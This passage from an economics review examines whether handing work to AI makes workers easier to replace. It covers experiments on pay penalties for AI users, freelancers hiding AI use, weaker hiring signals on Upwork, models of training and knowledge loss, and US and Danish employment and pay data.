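The researchers decided at random which posts to label as the work of AI users, so differences in quality can't explain the smaller real bonuses. Participants read that the new designer's job would take about an hour in both cases, so less time spent on the work can't easily explain the lower fee either. In another experiment, participants offered $54 to a designer who worked with another designer, $49 to one who worked alone and $35 to one who used AI, so they weren't simply penalising people for getting help.

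Participants paid AI users less mainly because they thought those workers deserved less credit. That effect was weaker when the designer's contract guaranteed a bonus. Participants were also less likely to reward higher productivity when it came from AI. When they imagined a small rise in their employees' productivity, 79% would have raised pay if told nothing about the cause, compared with 52% if told that new AI tools were responsible.

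These experiments measured pay, and an employer who pays someone less has one more reason to keep them. But a manager who gives the AI much of the credit for a sales report may also expect a lower-paid analyst with the same AI to do just as well.

### Whole tasks and partial help

In most of these experiments, people learned only whether someone had used AI, so the results don't distinguish the analyst from the colleague. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, varied how much someone had used it. They gave 491 people in the UK 40 pence each to keep or spend on destroying another person's £1 bonus. Each penny spent destroyed five pence, and the spender gained nothing. The other person had earned the bonus by correctly counting emojis in five pictures, in some cases with AI.

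Participants destroyed an average of 36% of the bonus of people who had used AI for all five pictures, and less when people had used it for fewer. Some people destroy money in such games without an obvious reason, so AI use may not explain the whole 36%. The experiment suggests that people resent heavier delegation more, but it varied how many whole tasks someone handed over, not how much thinking they did within each one. The participants also weren't deciding whether to employ anyone.

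*The New Social Image* (2026) varied how competent an AI was and how much initiative it took. Participants thought a job was less significant and required less varied skills when a competent AI took more initiative. This resembles the difference between the analyst and the colleague, but participants rated the job rather than the person doing it.

None of these researchers tested whether an employer would sooner replace someone who hands a whole task to AI than someone who stays engaged. The argument that managers will think worse of the analyst than of the colleague therefore depends on extending findings about heavier AI use to a decision nobody has studied directly.

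### Hiding AI use

Some workers hide their expertise from employers, and others hide their use of AI. A field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) showed that workers may even use AI less when an employer can see them using it. Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to identify objects in blurred images. The freelancers first chose an answer themselves and could then switch if an AI that was right 85% of the time disagreed, according to an earlier version of the paper (Almog, 2025).

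An evaluator then rated the freelancers, and higher ratings improved their chances of a second job at double the pay. A randomly chosen third of the freelancers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while the rest knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched.

Freelancers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when this was private and 26.2% when the evaluator could see it, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when it was visible. They gave up correct answers to look more independent, even though Almog had told them the evaluator would consider only their likely accuracy with the same AI. Telling them the evaluator knew about their good track record made no difference.

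Their fear had some basis. Almog later asked freelancers who had returned for the second job to rate one another, and paid them more when the people they rated highly were more accurate. They still gave lower ratings to people who relied on the AI, and three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. Of two equally accurate workers, the one who switched more probably got fewer answers right alone, so an employer could reasonably conclude that this worker contributed less beyond what the AI provided. But that matters little if the employer needs only accurate answers and will keep providing the AI.

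Hiding AI use is often easier than it was in this experiment. Almog cites research by Ling, Kale and Imas in which people under-reported their AI use even in a low-stakes university survey. But in Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, people who only reported that they hadn't used AI lost more of their bonus than those whose records showed it. When some workers hide their AI use, managers have reason to doubt everyone, including the colleague who truthfully says that the conclusions in the sales report are their own.

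### Weaker signals in hiring

Employers who hire strangers rely on signals such as cover letters, qualifications and references. A signal helps them find skilled people only if less skilled people struggle to produce it. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment by Cowgill and colleagues in which AI narrowed the gap between experts' and novices' cover letters, so employers chose less accurately. The paper also cites *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) as evidence that tailoring a letter to the job now gives applicants less of an advantage. That study used data from Freelancer.com, where employers couldn't directly see whether an applicant had used the site's AI writing tool.

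Siddiq and Zhang tested whether harder-to-fake signals had also lost value. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. The freelancers' profiles contained four kinds of information: self-presentation, credentials (such as education and past jobs), reputation (such as ratings and comments from earlier clients) and price.

The researchers used this information to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get each quarter. They calculated how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction by adding it to every possible combination of the others and averaging the results. They then compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 across job categories with different levels of AI exposure. The table compares the most exposed category, translation, with categories that had no exposure,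 such as audio production.

| Contribution to predicted demand | Change after ChatGPT | Change by the last year of data |
|---|---|---|
| Self-presentation | −2.8% | −3.9% |
| Credentials | −2.4% | −3.2% |
| Reputation | −2.9% | −3.5% |
| Price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

Comparing exposed and unexposed categories removes changes that affected all freelancers equally, but it assumes that these contributions would have changed in the same way in both without ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT's release, the contributions of the first three showed no clear sign of diverging, but that of price had already moved by about a seventh of the later effect.

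The four contributions add up to predicted demand, so when demand for exposed freelancers fell, at least one contribution had to fall too. The declines therefore don't by themselves show that clients cared less about skill. Siddiq and Zhang also compared freelancers whose profiles predicted high demand before ChatGPT with those whose profiles predicted low demand. The gap in contracts between the two groups narrowed by 6.2% more in the most exposed category than in unexposed ones, and by 10.3% more in the last year. Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers, but this shift was clear only in the last year.

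The researchers also randomly reshuffled the AI exposure scores among the 102 types of work. About a third of the reshuffles changed the gap between stronger and weaker profiles at least as much as the real scores did. Only 4.4% produced both a narrower gap and a shift to cheaper freelancers of at least the observed size. The evidence that clients now treat freelancers as more interchangeable is therefore suggestive. The profiles also date from March 2026, so everything in them except the reputation data may differ from what clients saw earlier. Freelancers who had closed their accounts are missing.

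The study doesn't show who used AI, so a translator who never used it could lose as much as one who delegated everything to it. Clients may also be right to give credentials less weight if AI has improved the work of less skilled freelancers. In that case, skilled freelancers are harder to identify and hiring one brings less extra benefit. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that the implications extend to ordinary employees. The effect may be weaker for them, because a manager who has worked with an employee for years knows much more than a client can learn from a profile.

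### Employers who want AI skills

Some employers now seek out people who use AI. Upwork (2025) reported in October that 58% of businesses planned to prioritise AI proficiency when hiring freelancers over the next three months. Upwork has a commercial interest in such demand, and the figure measures hiring plans rather than actual hires. Kim and colleagues cite an analysis of Indian job advertisements in which jobs requiring AI use offered higher wages, though those jobs may also have required other scarce skills.

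Employers who want AI skills do not necessarily reward workers for handing whole tasks to AI. The same Upwork report described rising demand for quality assurance and project management to deal with "workslop", poorly checked AI output that other people have to fix. An employer could welcome the colleague's use of AI and still object to the analyst's.

The penalty for using AI may fade as more managers use it themselves, since frequent users in Reif and colleagues' experiments judged other users less harshly. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that using AI reveals less about a person as it becomes standard, and that coworkers also respond to what AI helps a person achieve. But these studies don't track the penalty over time, and Almog's freelancers marked one another down even though they had all used the same AI.

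Even if the stigma disappears, managers may still struggle to tell whether the worker or the AI did the thinking. On Upwork, the measured effects were largest in the final year, when AI use was more common than ever.

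## How delegating entry-level work affects the training of later workers

A senior analyst and a trainee can both give AI the same sales report and ask why revenue fell. The senior has spent ten years explaining such falls and may slowly lose the skill, but can still notice when the AI's explanation is wrong. The trainee has never explained one and may never learn how if AI keeps doing the work.

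Trainees can also lose out when a senior worker delegates to AI. Suppose the senior used to leave the first draft to a trainee, then spent two hours going through the mistakes with them. AI now writes an equally good draft in minutes, and correcting it takes half an hour. The senior sensibly gives the job to AI and saves 90 minutes. The trainee loses both the practice and the corrections, or the employer never hires a trainee at all. The senior loses very little, and most of the loss falls on someone who had no say in the decision.

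### Paying for training with work

As Becker argued, rivals can hire trained workers away, so juniors often pay for general skills themselves by doing useful work for less than it is worth. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If AI reviews the contracts instead, the firm loses the income that made it worthwhile to train the associate.

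*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) examines when employers will still train novices in exchange for basic work. The paper assumes that trainees have no money and can't credibly promise to pay later, so they can offer only their work. AI makes basic work worthless to the employer as compensation for training, but it can also make fully trained people more productive. Training is at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

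A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose an unpaid trainee lawyer can leave at any time and earn whatever they can already produce, and both the trainee and the firm discount the future at 20% a year. The firm wants the trainee to become productive, but a trainee who learns too fast will leave. The fastest pace that keeps the trainee at the firm raises their output by 20% a year. This offsets the discounting, so every year of training is worth the same to the firm in today's money. Longer training gives the firm more of these years but means starting the trainee at a lower level. The firm gains most from five years of training, with the trainee starting at 1/e (37%) of a fully trained lawyer's output.

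| Output needed to beat AI | Output when fully trained | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £36,800 or less | £100,000 | 2.7 or more | 5 years | £184,000 |
| £50,000 | £100,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 years | £173,000 |
| £80,000 | £100,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | £89,000 |
| £80,000 | £240,000 | 3.0 | 5 years | £441,000 |

If recruiting and teaching a trainee costs £120,000, the firm stops hiring trainees in the third case. In the fourth case, AI does the same amount of the basic work, but the firm gains from training because there is much more to learn.

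A company could estimate its own ratio by comparing what a highly trained person produces with AI to what AI produces alone, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). Rayo suggests that universities could help by training students to add more than AI from their first day on the job. Trainees could also agree to work for lower pay after training, but they would need a way to make that promise binding.

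### Learning from weaker mentors

Juniors can end up less skilled even if employers hire as many of them as before. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who learn tacit knowledge by working beside an expert and become exactly as skilled as that expert. When AI takes over some of the novices' tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. The best experts let some go, and those novices move to less able experts.

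In Ide's illustration, each active expert employs 1.7 novices before the extra automation and 1.2 after it. Placing every novice then requires the top 83% of experts to work as mentors, up from the top 59%. Output rises by 68% at first, but its growth falls from about 30% to 10% per period. After three periods, or roughly 30 years if a period lasts ten, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the extra automation.

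In the model, novices would take a pay cut to keep learning from the best experts, but the most sought-after positions already pay nothing, and wages can't go below zero. Novices also can't borrow to pay the experts, because a lender can't verify or repossess tacit knowledge. If novices could pay, the best experts would have a reason to keep more of them.

The result can also reverse if automation saves experts enough supervision time to run more projects and take on more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI points towards displacement, but acknowledges that direct evidence of juniors moving to weaker mentors is scarce. There is better evidence that mentors matter. In a study by Emanuel and colleagues that Ide cites, younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code, and other employers were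 more likely to poach them.

### Two outcomes from the same cheap technology

Allowing juniors to pay for their training would not solve the problem described by Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*. In their model, people start as workers, who carry out tasks, and later become managers, who create new ones. A worker's skill grows in proportion to the number of tasks that technology leaves to people:

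growth in skill = δ × (all tasks − automated tasks).

Suppose δ is half a percentage point a year for each task workers still do. If an occupation has ten tasks and AI does four of them, workers' skill grows by 3% a year, and after ten years they are about a third more skilled. If it has eight tasks and AI does seven, their skill grows by 0.5% a year, or about 5% over ten years.

Employers use cheap AI to automate existing tasks, and managers use it to create new ones. For example, a sales department might start producing a weekly forecast for every shop, which would once have cost too much.

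The same technology can then lead to either of two lasting outcomes. If workers learn quickly, they put off becoming managers because waiting will raise their pay as managers. This leaves many skilled people available as workers, which keeps down the wage for a given amount of skill and gives employers less reason to automate. When these people do become managers, they are good at creating new tasks. If workers learn slowly, they gain little by waiting, so they become managers early, with little skill. The few remaining workers are expensive, so employers automate more, which leaves workers even less to learn from.

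In the simplest version of the model, the yearly growth in skill, φ, has to satisfy

1 + ln q = φ/φ̄ + (1/ε) ln(1 − φ/χ).

Here q is an index of the technology's price, φ̄ is how fast skill would grow without automation, χ is the share of people who leave working life each year, and ε reflects how quickly tasks become harder to automate. The table uses invented values of 8% for φ̄, 5% for χ and 4 for ε.

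| Price index (q) | Skill growth, low-learning outcome | Skill growth, high-learning outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.2% a year | 4.1% a year |
| 0.38 | 0.4% a year | 4.4% a year |
| 0.36 | 0 (AI does every task) | 4.5% a year |

As the price of the technology falls, learning stops in one economy and speeds up slightly in the other. In the high-learning outcome, new workers are better off and the economy produces more, net of technology spending. But the model does not determine which outcome an economy will reach, and where people have less capacity to learn on the job, only one may be possible. Afrouzi and colleagues leave it to later research to estimate how close real economies are to having two possible outcomes.

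The result depends on the assumption that people learn only from tasks that AI doesn't do. In the model, each task is done entirely by a worker or entirely by the technology, which leaves out engaged use. A trainee who questions the AI's draft until they understand it would learn nothing in this model, but the developers who questioned the AI about its code scored well on their quiz.

### Why no single firm or worker can correct this

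A firm that kept entry-level tasks for its workers to learn from would bear the whole cost, while much of the benefit would go to the workers' later employers. One worker's offer to take less pay would not change the firm's decision, because the firm decides whether to automate a task for its whole workforce. Many workers would have to accept a pay cut together, and each would do better by letting the others take the cut.

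Firms can't tell from their profits that anything is wrong. In Afrouzi and colleagues' numerical example, firms earn almost the same in both outcomes, because the savings from automation make up for having fewer tasks. Nearly all of the loss falls on workers.

These reasons are weaker for a large employer whose staff tend to stay, or one that teaches mainly firm-specific skills. Catrinescu cites IBM's announcement that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff. IBM also shifted these jobs away from coding and towards dealing with customers. This is one company's plan, but it suggests that some employers consider the later value of training.

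A general tax on AI would discourage employers from automating tasks, but it would also discourage managers from creating new ones. Afrouzi and colleagues therefore propose taxing the profits from automated tasks and subsidising what firms spend on creating new tasks, including managers' pay. The tax and the subsidy have the same rate because both make up for the value of learning that firms ignore. If counting this value reduced an employer's effective labour costs by 10%, the rate would be 27%, given the returns to scale in their numerical example.

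Subsidising wages would also help, but firms would then produce too much in the tasks that people already do. The proposed tax and subsidy would also be difficult to apply, because a tax office would have to distinguish between uses of the same AI subscription, such as writing a monthly sales report and helping a manager design a new service.

### The loss of shared knowledge

Trainees also learn from what people outside their firm have worked out and shared. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026) models how AI could shrink this shared knowledge. An analyst who investigates a fall in sales learns about their own company, but may also discover something about pricing that analysts elsewhere can use. If AI gives good enough advice about the company, the analyst stops investigating, and analysts elsewhere don't learn the general lesson.

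Each analyst may make better decisions with the AI's advice. But less shared knowledge makes investigating less rewarding for everyone, so people do even less of it. In the model, shared knowledge eventually disappears if AI advice is accurate enough and people sharply reduce their own effort in response. A colleague who keeps investigating would also be worse off, because their analysis builds on what others have found.

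The decline of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fits this account. Catrinescu reports that new questions fell from more than 200,000 a month at the site's peak in 2014 to 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. However, the decline began before ChatGPT's release and accelerated afterwards. Fewer questions also don't necessarily mean less new knowledge, since many of the missing ones may be routine questions that AI answers well.

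*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how much people reduce their effort when AI improves, although the collapse depends on it. It also disputes the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this in an extension where AI generates useful data. In that version, some shared knowledge always survives, but the harmful outcome remains possible unless the AI's data can fully replace what people find out.

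The proposed remedies are also controversial. One, described in a summary by the MIT Stone Center, is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible and favours better ways of pooling knowledge that people have checked. In Acemoglu and colleagues' own model, better pooling of human knowledge always makes people better off.

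### Scarcer experts and cheaper juniors

If employers train fewer people, current experts may become harder to replace with other people, because fewer will be qualified to succeed them. Juniors, though, may become easier to replace with AI, since it does the tasks employers hired them for and they have not yet learned much else.

Suppose 100 people can advise a client on what to do about falling sales. Five per cent of them retire each year, and employers used to train five replacements a year. If employers now train only two a year, about 76 advisers will be left after ten years. Each of them will be harder to replace with another person, whether or not they delegate their own work. A senior adviser who has AI write a draft that a trainee would have written adds slightly to this shortage and so becomes slightly harder to replace, contrary to the claim that delegating makes a worker easier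 to replace.

But scarcity protects experts only if employers still need them. If AI also cuts the number of advisers employers want from 100 to 60, then 76 advisers are too many, and each is easier to replace than before. Scarcity also will not protect someone who reaches a senior position after years of forwarding AI drafts, because they will lack the skill that made earlier seniors hard to replace.

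### A forecast for juniors and seniors

Catrinescu's model of a whole firm, published in September 2026 and revised in October, gives a timeline for these changes. In its main scenario, AI takes over documented work, so junior employment falls first and reaches its lowest point in 2027. AI companies then improve their systems on tasks that used to require experience. Juniors using AI take over those tasks, so the firm needs fewer seniors.

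Meanwhile, by 2035 the firm produces new seniors at 36% of the 2022 rate. Catrinescu assumes that juniors become experts only by doing work that AI can't do, and doing it without AI's help. Almost all of the decline comes from juniors delegating to AI. If they used no AI, the firm would still produce new seniors at 98% of the 2022 rate.

A firm with ten seniors in 2022 would have 6.8 in 2035 but need 7.2. If it also built its seniors' corrections into its AI, it would have 5.5 and need only 5. Whether seniors are scarce or in surplus therefore depends partly on how much of their knowledge the firm has built into its AI.

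The firm could raise the training rate to 59% by giving juniors a fifth of the difficult work to do unaided. They would do it less well, so annual output would be about 4% lower. A manager judged on this year's results would have little reason to accept that loss.

Catrinescu's reasoning is more convincing than the model's dates, because many of the model's rates are assumptions and the low point in 2027 follows from the assumed speed of AI adoption. If expertise requires unaided practice on difficult work, a firm that gives juniors no such practice will stop producing experts. But Catrinescu acknowledges that practice with AI might also build expertise if juniors have to deal with the consequences of its mistakes. The customer-support workers seem to have learned while using AI, although on simpler work.

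The model's prediction that the number of seniors would fall by 7% to 14% by mid-2026 already looks wrong, because payroll data show employment of experienced workers flat or rising in the same occupations. Catrinescu suggests that firms may be keeping staff they no longer need, or that demand for their products may have grown. The model does match the direction of the decline among young workers, but a much simpler model in which AI replaces juniors without harming anyone's later training would also predict that.

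Catrinescu expects payroll data to show by 2028 whether junior employment reaches its low point before senior employment declines. The data would show only the order of the job losses. To find out whether training has suffered, researchers would have to follow today's juniors for years and measure what they can do without AI.

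## What employment and pay data show

If handing whole tasks to AI makes workers easier to replace, the effect should eventually appear in employment and pay data. In the United States, employment of young people has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. But this is mostly because employers have hired fewer of them, so many of the people affected never got the jobs in which they could have handed tasks to AI.

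### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI. They used ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model alone could do this, and half if it would need extra software. For example, an occupation with ten equally important tasks scores 0.5 if the model alone could speed up four of them this much and would need extra software for another two. The ratings don't measure how workers actually use AI.

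Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the most AI-exposed of the five occupation groups, so there is no sign of AI destroying jobs on a large scale. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups is now 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other three, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

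The gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations. The separation rate for these workers, which counts both resignations and dismissals, fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations. This fits the models of the career ladder, in which AI does the tasks that firms used to hire juniors for, better than it fits the claim about the analyst, who already has a job.

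Employment figures can also miss the kind of replacement that the claim predicts, because a firm that replaces an analyst with someone cheaper still has one analyst. Many such swaps would raise the separation rate and lower starting pay. But separations have fallen at all ages and levels of exposure since 2022. Starting pay shows no obvious relationship with exposure for young recruits, and it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older ones. Some employers may still be making such swaps, but too few to stand out in these records.

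### Occupations where AI automates or augments

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use AI for each occupation's tasks, using data from Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude into automation and augmentation. The table shows how much employment growth differed when an occupation's automation or augmentation measure was one standard deviation higher, with the other measure and total usage held constant.

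| Age | More automation | More augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 points | +1.6 points (could be chance) |
| 26–30 | −3.6 points | +1.0 points (could be chance) |
| 41–49 | −0.8 points (could be chance) | +2.4 points |
| 50 and over | −0.6 points (could be chance) | +1.5 points (weak evidence) |

With newer releases of the index, the figure for automation among the youngest workers was −8.4 points.

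The table does not test the claim directly, because it compares occupations and the claim is about two people in the same one. Jobs are disappearing where people delegate and surviving where they stay engaged, which seems to fit the claim. But if an occupation's tasks are easy to automate, the colleague's job may be at as much risk as the analyst's.

Anthropic matches Claude conversations to occupations by task and can't be sure what job the user has, so the people counted under an occupation may not work in it. If a shop owner asks Claude for a sales analysis instead of paying an analyst, the conversation adds to the recorded automation of analysts' work, although no analyst has delegated anything.

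The results by age also count against deskilling as the explanation. Experienced workers have the most skill to lose, yet their employment hardly varies with automation. But deskilling may need longer to affect jobs. In Caosun and Aral's worked example, the analyst's output takes about seven years to fall below its old level, and the payroll records end less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

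Another possible explanation is the kind of knowledge each job requires. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and faster for experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. However, the result for young workers is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how many people in each occupation have degrees.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

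The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates can also make firms hire less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether higher rates, or differences between occupations other than AI exposure, could explain the gap. They used firms with records going back to 2018 and compared employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth.

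| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points (could be chance) |

Interest rates make almost no difference, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office work. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked, which would be unexpected if rates were the only cause.

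The timing of the decline makes it harder to attribute to AI, because Frank and colleagues found that AI-exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose sharply relative to other occupations early in the pandemic, peaked around mid-2020 and then declined. By November 2022 it had returned to about its 2018–2019 level. It then fell about another 17 percentage points, so the decline is unlikely to be only a correction after the pandemic boom. Other lasting changes, such as disrupted schooling, could still have contributed.

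Adjusting for education halves the gap. If young graduates fared badly for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller estimate is better. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn through formal education, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The data can't separate these explanations, because no occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35% graduates.

The size of the gap also depends on the source. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 percentage points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The payroll findings are therefore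 more reliable as evidence about analysts than about the whole economy.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, add that when they account for changes in each firm's overall hiring, their estimates now depend more on the choice of method than they used to. They describe their results as patterns, not as estimates of what AI caused.

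### How the Economic Index classifies AI use

The Economic Index has Claude sort anonymised conversations into five types. Anthropic counts two of them as automation:

- **Directive:** the user gives Claude a task, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.
- **Feedback loop:** the user passes back results, such as error messages, until the task is done.

The other three count as augmentation:

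- **Task iteration:** the user and Claude refine the work over several rounds.
- **Learning:** the user asks for explanations.
- **Validation:** the user asks Claude to check work the user has done.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent exact shares of conversations in each category on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A few conversations fit neither category.

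| Month | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation on Claude.ai had risen slightly again by February 2026. People who had used Claude for at least six months gave it fewer directive requests than newer users did. They may have learned to work with it more closely, or early users may always have worked that way.

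The analyst's single request for a finished sales report would count as directive. A memo can count as automation even if the worker edits it heavily, and someone who asks for five rewrites counts as augmenting even if they don't check any figures.

Chat also accounts for a shrinking share of the work people delegate. In June, Anthropic (2026) compared chat and its office agent, Cowork, with its coding agent, Claude Code. Producing a blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human instruction in Claude Code. About two thirds of the overall difference in how much people left Claude to decide came from their delegating more of the work on the same kinds of task in Claude Code, and the rest came from their using it to produce different things.

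The same report links about 9,700 users' survey answers to samples of how they used Claude. Users who delegated the most expected AI to take over more of their tasks within a year. Yet they were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and felt that their skills were becoming more valuable. One would expect the opposite if they sensed that they were becoming easier to replace.

However, people can lose skill without noticing, and those with secure jobs may feel freer to delegate. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. The survey also left out people who rarely use Claude. It measured what users expected to happen to their pay and jobs, which may differ from what happens.

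### Removing AI's tasks from a job

Appel and colleagues also calculated how the skill a job requires would change if AI took over the tasks people already use Claude for. Official data give years of schooling only for whole occupations, so they first trained a model to predict the schooling each task needs from the task's wording. A legal secretary's job normally requires 12 years of schooling, for example, but the model predicted 17.7 for one of its tasks, searching for laws and court decisions relevant to a case, because that task resembles lawyers' work.

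Tasks averaged 13.2 years in the American economy and 14.4 years in the Claude data. The researchers then removed every task found in the Claude data from each occupation and compared the average for the remaining tasks with the original average.

Travel agents' tasks, for example, include planning and selling tours (13.5 years), calculating travel costs (13.4), issuing tickets (12.0) and collecting payment (11.5). If these four tasks made up the whole job and counted equally, the average would be 12.6 years. People use Claude for the planning and the cost calculations, and without those two tasks the average would fall to about 11.8.

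In this calculation, the average schooling that jobs require falls across the economy. Technical writers, for example, would no longer follow developments in their field but would still draw sketches. The average would rise for property managers, because AI would take over their record-keeping and leave them the negotiations.

These results assume that a task disappears from the job once it appears in the Claude data. But about half of the conversations were augmentation, and Claude succeeded in only about two thirds of college-level conversations in November 2025. The calculation also adds no new tasks to the job, and it uses schooling to measure skill, so an electrician's wiring counts as low-skilled even though few people can do it safely.

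The calculation describes job deskilling, and nobody tested whether travel agents themselves had lost any skills. An agent who stops planning tours still knows how to plan one, at least at first, but could become easier to replace because more people can issue tickets than can plan a tour. How easy the agent is to replace depends on the hardest task left, so the average across tasks is a poor guide.

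### Changes in what occupations require

Cantarella and colleagues studied how job requirements changed between 2011 and 2025. Their main measure of AI exposure uses 383 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. They matched each benchmark to the human capabilities whose official descriptions it most resembled, such as deductive reasoning or reading comprehension. They then compared each occupation's AI exposure with the change in its required proficiency, giving more weight to the capabilities that matter most in that occupation.

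Across 372 occupations, an increase of 0.25 in exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 3.5 percentage points in overall requirements. Within an occupation, when one capability was 0.25 more exposed than another, the more exposed one was associated with a rise of 0.5 points in required proficiency. The researchers interpret the overall fall as a narrowing of jobs, but their measure combines the proficiency required across all capabilities, so the fall could also mean that jobs became less demanding.

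The overall fall is statistically significant at roughly the 5% level. When the researchers analysed skills, knowledge and abilities separately, only abilities (more lasting traits such as memory or physical strength) showed a reliable decline. A second exposure index, based on counts of AI publications, gave a larger overall fall of 6.5 points. But that index ranks stamina as the capability most exposed to AI, apparently because it includes research on robots.

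It is hard to attribute the changes in job requirements to generative AI, because they start in 2011, more than a decade before most offices had such a tool. The benchmark scores cover 2023 to 2025. Earlier software could have narrowed the same jobs.

### Firms and workers that adopt AI

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't gives somewhat more direct evidence about the people using it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger used résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to introduce generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. As in the payroll data, the decline in junior employment came mainly from slower hiring.

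Firms don't adopt AI at random, though. A firm that is cutting costs might freeze junior hiring and advertise for an AI specialist in the same month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that it is hard to tell which firms have adopted AI, and that some may cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do later.

Anthropic is an extreme case of AI adoption. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior roles make up a shrinking share of the company's technical openings. By August 2026, employees' AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they build tools to monitor the agents instead.

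Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise. If other employers do the same, forgetting how to calculate a growth rate may matter less to an analyst's job than losing the judgement to question the result. But Anthropic builds AI and has been growing fast, so its staff may be much safer from replacement than an analyst at an ordinary company.

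The best evidence on individual workers' pay comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, and compared workers who had taken up AI chatbots with those who hadn't. Keen or able workers may adopt chatbots sooner, which could skew that comparison. To limit this bias, they also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

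This is good evidence that simply using a chatbot did not quickly make Danish workers poorer. It is weaker evidence about delegation, because an average effect of zero could include losses for people like the analyst and gains for people like the colleague. The surveys also predate the widespread use of agents. The Danish and American results needn't conflict, since slower hiring of young people can leave existing workers' pay unchanged.

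### Pay, freelancers and layoffs in 2026

American pay had also changed little by June 2026. In the payroll data, trends in base pay differ little by age or AI exposure. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay after inflation grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true for both older and younger workers. The data leave out bonuses, commission and shares, which are largest in the well-paid jobs most exposed to AI, so a cut to an analyst's bonus would not show up.

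Pay may also be slow to adjust, since employers rarely cut salaries. Another possible reason, based on Autor and Thompson's theory, is that lower pay in jobs that lose expert tasks may offset higher pay in jobs that lose easy ones.

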